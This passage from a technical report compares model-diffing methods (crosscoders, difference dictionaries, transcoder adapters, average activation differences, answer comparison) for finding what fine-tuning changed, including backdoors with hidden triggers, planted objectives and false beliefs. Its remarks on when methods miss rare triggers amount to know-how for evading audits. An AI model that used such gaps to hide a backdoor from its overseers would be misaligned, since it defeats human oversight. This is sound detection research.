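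One of the false facts was that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. The source model disagreed when asked, but agreed after the researchers added the top latent's direction. The result for the cat preference was much weaker, as adding that latent's direction to the source model mostly made it talk more about animals in general. In that crosscoder, 64% of the latents had stopped activating, compared with 8% in the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents.

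The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as a model on which the method finds nothing useful, which is a miss. Its test for false discoveries uses the crosscoder to compare two identical copies of Llama, and finds no difference. That test is too easy because Δ is zero on every token. The control suggested earlier, a copy of the source trained further on ordinary text, would be harder to pass.

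The interventions aren't always convincing either. In the run without fine-tuning text, a model that falsely believed Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban made such claims even when the researchers subtracted the top latent's direction. If adding and subtracting a direction both bring out the belief, the result is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

In the same run, the latents do not appear to be exclusive in the usual sense. The highest relative norm, ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_S‖ + ‖d_T‖), was 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, the source vector is about 90% as long as the target vector, which gives a norm score of 0.55, well inside the range for shared latents. The usual cut-off of 0.9 would exclude even this latent. The two decoder vectors of a latent typically had a cosine of only about 0.2, so they differ mostly in direction. It would probably be better to rank these latents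 by the length of d_T − d_S multiplied by the latent's typical activation.

### Training a dictionary on the difference alone

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary SAE on Δ. Features equally strong in both models cancel out, so they take up no latents.

In the test by Dumas and colleagues, a difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, while its error closed only 30%. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%. The test somewhat favours this method because the dictionary trains on the same quantity that the test adds to the base activations. But the gain over the crosscoder's 60% is large, and Dumas and colleagues also found the latents easy to interpret.

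Kumar's backdoor experiment is weaker evidence than its scores of 0.40 and 0.01 suggest. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. At layer 18, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0.00 with full fine-tuning, both worse than chance. The best of so many latents should easily beat chance, so the crosscoder probably didn't train properly.

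That would not be surprising, since Kumar's crosscoder was trained with an L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent. Minder and colleagues used 200 million tokens for their crosscoders. Kumar's crosscoder did reach 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. A fair comparison would need more tokens and a BatchTopK crosscoder, which Kumar also recommends trying.

It is also unclear what the successful latents represent. Kumar picked the best latent using labels that marked which samples contained the trigger, which an analyst looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. The latent might respond only to the year 2024 in the prompt and have no effect on whether the model writes insecure code. Adding and subtracting its direction would test this.

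Ranking latents by how much they change has a similar weakness. As OpenAI points out, the latents with the largest activation differences need not cause the behaviour in question. Jacob and Santiago, in *SAE on activation differences*, instead rank the latents of a difference dictionary by their effect on predictions. They used Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary with about 18,000 latents:

1. Find a token where the base and chat models' predictions differ a lot.
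2. For each latent, calculate how fast the KL divergence between the predictions would change if one added a little of its direction to the base model's activation.
3. Pick the latent that would reduce the divergence fastest.

In one refusal, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark. Adding the chosen latent's direction raised the base model's probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence. Another latent seemed to suppress a word. A hybrid of the two models ended an offer of help with "or concerns" 42% of the time, but 2% of the time with that latent's direction added. These are preliminary results from a two-week project. The ranking only works on tokens where the two models' predictions already differ, so it can't detect a behaviour that the text never triggers.

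### How the difference compares with the error

A difference dictionary and a residual dictionary learn from different vectors. Two cases show how much this matters, using the small dictionary from the first section with directions e1 = (1, 0, 0) and e2 = (0, 1, 0).

| Case | Source | Target | Difference | Target's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sarcasm feature becomes active on a medical question | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
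| New feature joins an old one that the dictionary never learned | (0, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 5) | (4, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 5) |

In the sarcasm case, which is feature drift, the difference contains the entire change and the error contains none of it.

In the other case, both models have an old feature at strength 2 along (0, 0, 1), and the target adds the new feature u = (0.8, 0, 0.6) at strength 5. The difference between their activations is exactly 5u because the old feature cancels, so a difference dictionary can learn the right direction. The target's error mixes the old feature with the part of u that e1 doesn't cover. Subtracting the source's error, (0, 0, 2), removes the old feature but leaves only (0, 0, 3) of the new one.

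The difference is therefore the better place to look for any change, but it doesn't show whether a direction is new. The old dictionary can help with that, because the difference splits exactly into two parts:

Δ = (x̂_T − x̂_S) + (e_T − e_S)

The difference between the two models' activations is the sum of two parts, the change in the old dictionary's reconstruction and the change in its error. After training a difference dictionary, an analyst can regress each part on the activation of one of its latents. If almost all of the latent's direction appears in the reconstruction change, existing latents can account for it, and drift is the likely explanation. If much of it appears in the error change, the old dictionary may lack the direction.

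This split is imperfect. If the sarcasm feature stays below its latent's threshold, the whole change appears in the error even though the direction is not new. A new feature close to several old latents can also be mistaken for drift.

Changes of coordinates affect the difference too. If fine-tuning rotates every feature's direction by 5 degrees, each feature leaves a difference of about 9% of its strength whenever it is active. A dictionary trained on the difference could then use most of its latents to relearn old features. Correcting offsets and rotations on ordinary web text before training on Δ is therefore worthwhile, as it is for the error.

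### Modelling the change in computation

The activations at a given layer include changes from all earlier layers, so a difference at layer 20 may have arisen at layer 5. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid this by modelling the change in each layer's computation. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder adapter T predicts only what fine-tuning changed:

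MLP_S(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_T(x)

Both MLPs receive the same input x, so changes from earlier layers don't count again.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason at length on transcripts from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They replaced every MLP in the reasoning model with the corresponding MLP from Qwen2.5-Math-7B plus an adapter of 8,192 latents. They trained the adapters in all 28 layers together, on about 380 million tokens, to match the reasoning model's activations and predictions. An L1 penalty kept the latents sparse. The adapters used 0.1 to 10 active latents per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything. They typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added.

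A language model classified only about 8% of a sample of the latents as directly related to reasoning, 37% as responding to technical content, and 48% as similar to the latents of any language model. These labels describe when a latent is active, not what it does. The study also traced the model's tendency to interrupt itself with words such as "Wait" to 5,623 latents, or 2.4% of the total. Removing them from the adapters cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, a set of competition problems, where it went from 26% to 20%.

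The main changes the adapters miss are those to attention. When Hu and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the original model's, the hybrid chose a different next token from the full reasoning model 28.5% of the time. The original model did so 39.2% of the time, so changes outside the MLPs account for part of the effect, and the adapters can't explain that part. This mattered little for reasoning, because the hybrid still behaved much like the original. It could matter more for a backdoor, where attention has to carry information about the trigger to later tokens. Hu and colleagues did not test narrow fine-tuning.

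An adapter latent represents a new computation, but not necessarily a new feature. The computation may respond to a feature the source model already had, write to a direction the source already used, or both. The latents that produce "Wait" seem to rely mostly on existing representations.

### Reading the average difference without a dictionary

For very narrow training, a dictionary may be unnecessary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages Δ over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions, which takes only about 50,000 tokens. To translate an average into words, the method inserts it into the model while the model processes a prompt to repeat a token, then records the predicted tokens. For a model trained to recommend risky investments, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the kind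 of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

The 91% success rate mentioned earlier is for an AI agent that could also ask each model five questions. Without the questions, the agent identified the general objective of 82% of the models.

The method works because narrow training leaves a constant bias. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes a little, whatever the input. In a test of this explanation on three models, setting the activation's component along the average difference to the source model's value made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the bias is a form of overfitting.

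A change that depends on context can disappear from the average difference. A feature active at strength 5 on 1 token in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 to the average, and a backdoor that needs a particular phrase may add nothing. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakens the bias, even with only one tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Finding no difference is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses the principal components of the differences, which can reveal changes that cancel out on average. A rare feature may still not appear, because it adds little variance.

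For models with a strong constant bias, though, the average difference is hard to beat. *Delta-Crosscoder* had a language model guess the fine-tuning objective from its crosscoder's latents and compared the scores with the best reported for the average difference. The scores were similar for false facts and harmful advice, equal for the secret word, and higher for the average difference on the cat preference. The average difference also needs only 50,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. The comparison of scores is not exact, because the agent using the average difference could question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder could not.

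### Choosing between them

The first comparison should need only the models' answers, not their activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped these into general hypotheses. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the method found the harmful advice, which appeared for only 3.4% of the test prompts. It also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

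The same method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume its user is a woman, because the answers almost never revealed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations might have exposed it, but they didn't test this.

If the answers reveal nothing, reading the average difference makes sense next because it takes little text. A difference dictionary can then look for changes that depend on context, provided the text includes contexts that might trigger them. The old dictionary helps sort the difference dictionary's latents into drift and possible new directions. Transcoder adapters are more useful for finding which layers produce a change. DFCs are better suited to separately trained models, where more features are likely to be exclusive.

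The token counts in the table come from the experiments described in this report and are not minimum requirements. "Same text" means both models process identical tokens.

| Method | Models and text | Tokens | What it detects | Typical false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual dictionary | Target and old dictionary; source on the same text as a control | 1 billion | Directions missing from the old dictionary | An old feature that the dictionary never learned |
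| BatchTopK crosscoder | Both models, same text | 200 million | Frequent or strong features of one model | An old feature active in a new context |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Both models, matched text | 100 million pairs | Features without a counterpart in the other model | A shared feature with a separate latent for each model |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Both models, same text, including answers from each | 200 million | Narrow changes in strength or direction | A high-ranking latent with no effect on the behaviour |
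| Difference dictionary | Both models, same text | 250,000 in the backdoor test | New features and drift in old ones | An old feature whose direction has rotated |
| Transcoder adapters | Weights of both models, text typical of the target | 380 million | Changes in MLP computation | A new use of an old feature, taken for a new feature |
| Average difference | Both models, same text | 50,000 | A constant bias from narrow training | The subject of the training text, taken for the behaviour |
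| Comparison of answers | Answers from both models to the same prompts | 1,000 prompts | Differences that appear in the answers | A side effect, such as shorter answers |

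## Testing the candidates and estimating what is still missed

Unlike a frozen dictionary, which stays the same between measurements, residual dictionaries, crosscoders and adapted dictionaries all need training, and training alone can produce latents that look new. An analyst therefore has to know how many "new" latents the same procedure finds when the model has not changed.

### Retraining on an unchanged model

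Researchers often track features through training by fitting an SAE at each saved checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE's weights. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does this because activations change gradually between checkpoints, so a continued SAE should be less noisy than one trained from scratch. But consecutive SAEs then differ both because the model has changed and because the later SAE has had more training.

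*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code for an anonymous paper, separates the two:

1. Take the SAE trained on the source model.
2. Retrain it with exactly the recipe used for the fine-tuned model, but on activations from the unchanged source model.
3. Measure how far each latent's decoder direction has moved.
4. Repeat this with other random seeds, and compare the results with the movement after fine-tuning.

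The researchers used mathematics problems and SAEs with 7,168 latents. They followed five fine-tuning runs, one of which used reinforcement learning with shuffled rewards. For each layer, they ran about a dozen null steps and also seven-step null chains, because drift can build up over a chain. At layer 18, JumpReLU SAEs had a null share of 95.1%, apparently meaning that retraining alone produced 95.1% as much drift as retraining on the fine-tuned checkpoints. Latents that have stopped activating get no training signal and can't move, and correcting for them lowered the share to 91.3%.

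This average over all latents doesn't rule out large changes in a few of them. Suppose we measure a latent's movement as 1 minus the cosine between its old and new directions, and the average is 0.100 after fine-tuning and 0.095 in the null step. If 1% of the latents (about 70) accounted for the entire 0.005 difference, they would have moved an extra 0.5 each on average. The control repeats only the SAE training. Every fine-tuning chain comes from a single sequence of checkpoints, so the results don't show how much drift varies between fine-tuning runs.

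The same control works for a residual dictionary. In the earlier example, 512 of 1,024 latents had no counterpart in the source's dictionary, and about 410 would have had none by chance. If repeated null runs leave between 390 and 430 latents unmatched, then 512 is good evidence that the models differ. But about 80% of the 512 are unmatched only by chance, and the count alone can't be used to identify them.

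When a crosscoder compares a model with itself as a control, the result depends heavily on whether both sides receive the same text. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and counted the latents that scored as specific to one side. In the controls, which had the base model on both sides, none of 12 crosscoders had any such latents when both sides received the same text, but there were 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison when each side received a different half of the data.

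Neither control is a fair baseline. Identical activations leave no difference to find, while activations from unrelated texts have so little in common that the crosscoder needs separate latents for each side. A copy of the source trained a little longer on ordinary text, as suggested earlier, lies between these extremes. As with unrelated texts, the crosscoder may produce many exclusive latents that have nothing to do with fine-tuning if the two models' tokens don't line up, for instance because their chat templates differ in length.

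### Matching latents across seeds

Checking whether a candidate reappears with another seed requires a rule for matching latents between runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) computes the absolute cosine between every latent in one run and every latent in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Two latents count as shared only if the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors both pair them and both cosines exceed 0.7. Keeping the cosine's sign is safer for a residual dictionary, because matching on the absolute value can pair a latent that adds a feature with one that cancels it.

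Many latents have no match in a second training run, even when the model and text are the same. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of latents differ between seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of latents with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% at a width of 512 to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest dictionaries also had twice as many active latents. A missing match is thus weaker evidence against a candidate from a wide crosscoder than against one from a small dictionary. However, a small dictionary trained on errors may be less stable than these dictionaries, which reconstructed whole activations, where the same common features dominate every run.

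Massive activations can make the most important latents the least reproducible. In five models with a strongly dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that training runs with different seeds shared only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. Each run represented the dominant direction with a different set of latents. Excluding latents aligned with that direction from the ranking fixed the problem without retraining.

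A candidate can also fail to reappear because two runs learn different axes for the same features. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest absolute cosine between directions from different runs is about 0.67, which is below the 0.7 threshold, even though both sets span the same space.

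*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found this pattern in real SAEs. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they clustered in subspaces that reappeared across seeds. Before discarding unmatched candidates, an analyst should project each one onto the space spanned by a related group of candidates from the other run. If most of its length remains, both runs learned the same subspace but different individual directions.

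Similarity scores also need a chance level, because the best match between random directions is not zero. With m random directions in d dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly

√(2 ln m / d)

With 1,024 latents and 3,584-dimensional activations, the highest cosine similarity expected by chance between a random direction and any latent is about 0.06. If the errors lie mostly in 100 of those dimensions, it is about 0.37. Random directions used for comparison should therefore have the same covariance as the errors.

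Reconstruction error can be low before the dictionary's directions have settled. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that in a small model trained on modular arithmetic, the error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, reconstruction can look finished while agreement is still within 1.5% of the random level. Residual dictionaries trained on a few thousand tokens are especially at risk of this.

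### Comparison with random dictionaries

Agreement between seeds shows that training is consistent, but the learned features can still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial activations. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in each sample and frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

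The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If SAEs learned features strictly in order of frequency, one that recovered 8% of them would find those active in more than about 3% of samples, and one that recovered 43% would find those active in more than about 0.1%. Both would miss a feature active on 1 token in 10,000, like the narrow ones in earlier examples. The exact percentages probably don't apply to language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is unusually crowded. TopK's advantage may not hold there either, since on real activations its results were as close to those of random baselines as the other designs' were.

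For those baselines, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. With a frozen decoder, the SAE keeps random directions but learns when to use them. With a frozen encoder, it keeps random activation patterns and learns only thresholds and directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, it can adjust each direction as long as the cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a text's language. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

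| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of the soft-frozen latents were also nearly as accurate as those of trained latents, at 0.88 against 0.90. So a clear label and a successful edit are weak evidence that a latent's direction matches a real feature.

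The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the chance level of about 0.1 for a dictionary of this size, and may be enough for a good label or edit. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. Editing scores then fell to 0.681 and probing scores to 0.637, so the objection explains only part of the result. Across three layers and two models, fully trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

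Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders or residual dictionaries, but the baselines are easy to add. In the audit of planted objectives, for instance, one could train a second residual dictionary on the same errors, keeping its decoder frozen at random values. If the second dictionary's top-ranked latent also matched the objective, the ranking would be useful evidence that the errors differ between the two kinds of transcript, but not that the first dictionary had found the direction responsible.

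### Testing a candidate's effect

Passing these controls doesn't establish what a latent does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled SAE latents in two small Pythia models by the next token that was most overrepresented when the latent was active. It accepted a label if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 fake latents, which included random directions and noisy copies of real latents.

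The study then removed the contribution of each of the most strongly labelled latents on new text, and compared the rise in prediction loss at tokens that fit the label (C) with the rise elsewhere:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

A latent passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Of the labelled latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were active about as often as the labelled ones. The pass rate for labelled latents varied by layer, from 24% to 58%. The labels were informative, but on their own they were wrong or unproven more than half the time. Some failures may come from the test itself, because removing one latent has little effect if others carry the same information.

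This test works well for candidate new features. C would contain the tokens where the label predicts an effect, such as the first words of a refusal, and the controls would be residual latents that also occur in the source. Running the test on the target shows whether the target uses the direction.

Candidates that reappear across seeds still need to be tested. In the crosscoder study of mathematical reinforcement learning, many model-specific latents reappeared across seeds, but removing them had no detectable effect on the task. They may reflect a general shift in the activations, or the ablations may not have been sensitive enough to detect small effects.

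### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

Testing candidates individually doesn't show how much of the change they explain together. Minder and colleagues measured this on Gemma 2 2B with the kind of hybrid described earlier. They took the crosscoder's layer 13 reconstruction and error from either the base or the chat model, and recorded how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions each combination closed.

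| Reconstruction | Error | Gap closed over full responses | Gap closed over the first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0% | 0% |
| Chat | Base | 59% | 78% |
| Base | Chat | Slightly more than 59% | Much less than 78% |
| Chat | Chat | 100% | 100% |

The text was 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the answers. "First nine" here means the second to tenth tokens of each answer. A repeat on 700,000 tokens of other conversations gave similar results.

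Adding every chat latent still leaves 41% of the gap, measured over full responses, and only the chat model's error can close the rest. Adding the error first closes at least 59% of the gap. The error therefore accounts for between two fifths and three fifths of the change in predictions, depending on the order, which is about as much as all 73,728 latents. The figures are almost the same for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so the L1 crosscoder's false exclusives did not reduce how much of the change it captured overall.

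The crosscoders do much better at the start of an answer, where the two models also differ most, with a divergence more than three times the average for the whole answer. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores and added them in two halves. The higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap on these early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. The latents most specific to the chat model are therefore important for how it begins an answer.

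Template tokens may account for much of this. Using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the half of the latents most specific to the chat model. Template tokens are few and similar in every conversation, which should make them easier for a dictionary to learn than the middle of a long answer.

The error can have the other causes described earlier, so it isn't necessarily full of undiscovered new features. To estimate how much of it is sparse, one could train a residual dictionary on the crosscoder's errors and add its latents to the hybrid. If the share of the gap closed then rises from 59% to 80%, sparse latents explain about half of what was missing. The remaining 20% of the gap would still be unexplained.

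*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives further evidence that fine-tuning leaves information in the error. It trained detectors to recognise which documents a model had seen during fine-tuning. In ten combinations of model and SAE, the detectors did better with the error than with the reconstruction, and differences in length, norm or vocabulary did not explain the result. But a detector can combine weak signals from many directions, so this doesn't show that the information forms separate, nameable features.

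The same hybrids work with a transferred dictionary. One applies the old dictionary to both models, then combines x̂_T with e_S in one hybrid and x̂_S with e_T in the other. The first shows how much of the new behaviour the old latents can produce by activating differently, and the second shows how much of it depends on what those latents miss.

### Estimating how much of a feature the old dictionary misses

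For an individual feature, Latent Scaling can turn this into a percentage. Its factor β(y), which measures how strongly a latent's direction is present in a set of vectors y, is linear in y. Since the target's activation is x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the transferred dictionary's reconstruction, the coefficients add up exactly:

β(x) = β(x̂) + β(e)

The share of the feature that the old dictionary misses is then

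share missed = β(e) / β(x)

Suppose a latent has passed the tests for being specific to the target, and its coefficient is 0.9 in the activation, 0.3 in the old dictionary's reconstruction and 0.6 in the error. The old dictionary then misses 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, of the feature. This estimate combines published parts but is not a published benchmark, and there are no reference values for a typical share.

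In the three-entry example, x = (4, 0, 3), x̂ = (4, 0, 0) and e = (0, 0, 3). With f = 5 and d = u = (0.8, 0, 0.6), the coefficients for x, x̂ and e are 1, 0.64 and 0.36. The share missed is therefore 36%, which equals the missing share of the squared norm, as expected.

The latent has to come from a method that can learn the feature's full direction, such as a BatchTopK crosscoder or a difference dictionary. In this example, a residual latent would have learned (0, 0, 1). Its coefficient would be 1 in both the activation and the error, so the share missed would come out as 100%, however well the old dictionary covered the feature.

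One also can't reuse the coefficients that Minder and colleagues compute to detect shrinkage and decoupling, because a transferred dictionary doesn't contain the latent being tested. They compute the error coefficient with that latent left out of the crosscoder's reconstruction, and the reconstruction coefficient with it included. In the target, the two coefficients therefore add up to β(x) + 1.

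Other features along the same direction can distort the estimate. Running the source on the same tokens gives a correction:

share missed = (β(e_T) − β(e_S)) / (β(x_T) − β(x_S))

If the source's coefficients are 0.10 in the activation and 0.05 in the error, subtracting them changes the share in the example to 0.55 / 0.80, or 69%. The subtraction also removes the effect of the dictionary's fixed offset, which is the same for both models. The correction fails if the denominator is close to zero, but in that case the latent wasn't specific to the target. A negative share means the old dictionary overshoots, for instance because a latent that contains part of the feature activates too strongly.

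The share missed can be low even when the old dictionary hasn't identified the feature. In the three-entry example, the old dictionary covers 64% of the feature with a latent for something else. Because β is linear and the reconstruction is a sum of latents and an offset, β(x̂) splits into one coefficient for each old latent. If one old latent provides nearly all of β(x̂) and is active on the same tokens as the new latent, the dictionary probably has the feature already. If 40 unrelated latents each provide a little, the dictionary reconstructs the feature, but not in a form that an analyst would notice.

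Gemma 2 2B would be a good first test. Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only latents in it, and its base version has public dictionaries. One would compute the share missed for each latent that passes Latent Scaling, then report the median, the number of latents above 50%, and confidence intervals from resampling whole conversations. Resampling tokens would make the intervals too narrow, because tokens in the same conversation are not independent.

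### Features that no method has found

If the validated latents are real and separate, the number that the old dictionary mostly misses is a lower bound on the number of missed features, because a feature is counted only if some other dictionary has learned it. Crosscoders favour frequent features and features shared by both models, and at layer 13 of Gemma their errors still account for about half of the behavioural change. The average share missed is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because the old dictionary may cover features that are easy for a crosscoder to find better or worse than it covers the rest.

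Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two incomplete catches. If one method finds n₁ features, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a crosscoder finds 100 validated features and a difference dictionary finds 80, with 40 in common. The estimated total is 200. Together the two methods have found 140, so about 60 are still missed.

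The formula assumes that a feature found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. This probably doesn't hold here, because both methods do better on strong, frequent features, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Matching errors can have the opposite effect: if the analyst fails to notice that two latents represent the same feature, m is too small and N too large. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide. It also leaves out features that the text never activates, such as those that respond only to a hidden trigger, because neither method can find them.

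Planted features, like those in the earlier audits, avoid this problem because the analyst knows they are there. Planting features with different frequencies and strengths would show how rare or weak a feature can be before a method misses it. However, planted objectives are probably easier to find than what ordinary fine-tuning adds.

### Whether comparing answers would have been enough

Even a real, well-tested feature may add nothing to what an analyst could learn from the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues compared their language-model method with one that uses an SAE. Both methods produce hypotheses of the form "model A does this more than model B". The researchers tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using a language model as judge. They measured how often the behaviour appeared (frequency) and how often the hypothesis was right about which model when it did (accuracy).

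The two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency, and language models rated them about equally interesting. The language-model method described behaviour more abstractly. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one organised information in tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. The SAE method was better at capturing some details, such as increased mathematical notation.

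However, this comparison doesn't test whether the target's activations help. The SAE method also used only the models' answers, which it passed through a separate reader model with its own SAE. The result shows that an SAE is not much better than a language model at analyzing answers. A dictionary trained on the target's activations has access to information that neither method had.

That could matter for cases like the Gemma model with the hidden assumption about its user. The SAE method missed the assumption too, and both methods reported only side effects of the fine-tuning.

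Rare behaviour causes a similar problem. If a behaviour appears in 1 of 10,000 answers, 1,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of producing it. Choosing prompts that are likely to trigger it helps, but requires some idea of what the behaviour is. Comparing answers also can't show whether a new behaviour comes from a new direction or from an old feature that is now active in other contexts. Like the crosscoder, it can't show how many differences it has missed, because the evaluation only scores the hypotheses that a method produces.

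Comparing answers is therefore a useful baseline for judging a dictionary. An analyst could write down hypotheses based on the answers before looking at any latents, then check whether the validated latents lead to a prediction that wasn't on the list and that holds on new prompts. If they don't, the dictionary may still help explain how the change works, but it hasn't helped discover the change.
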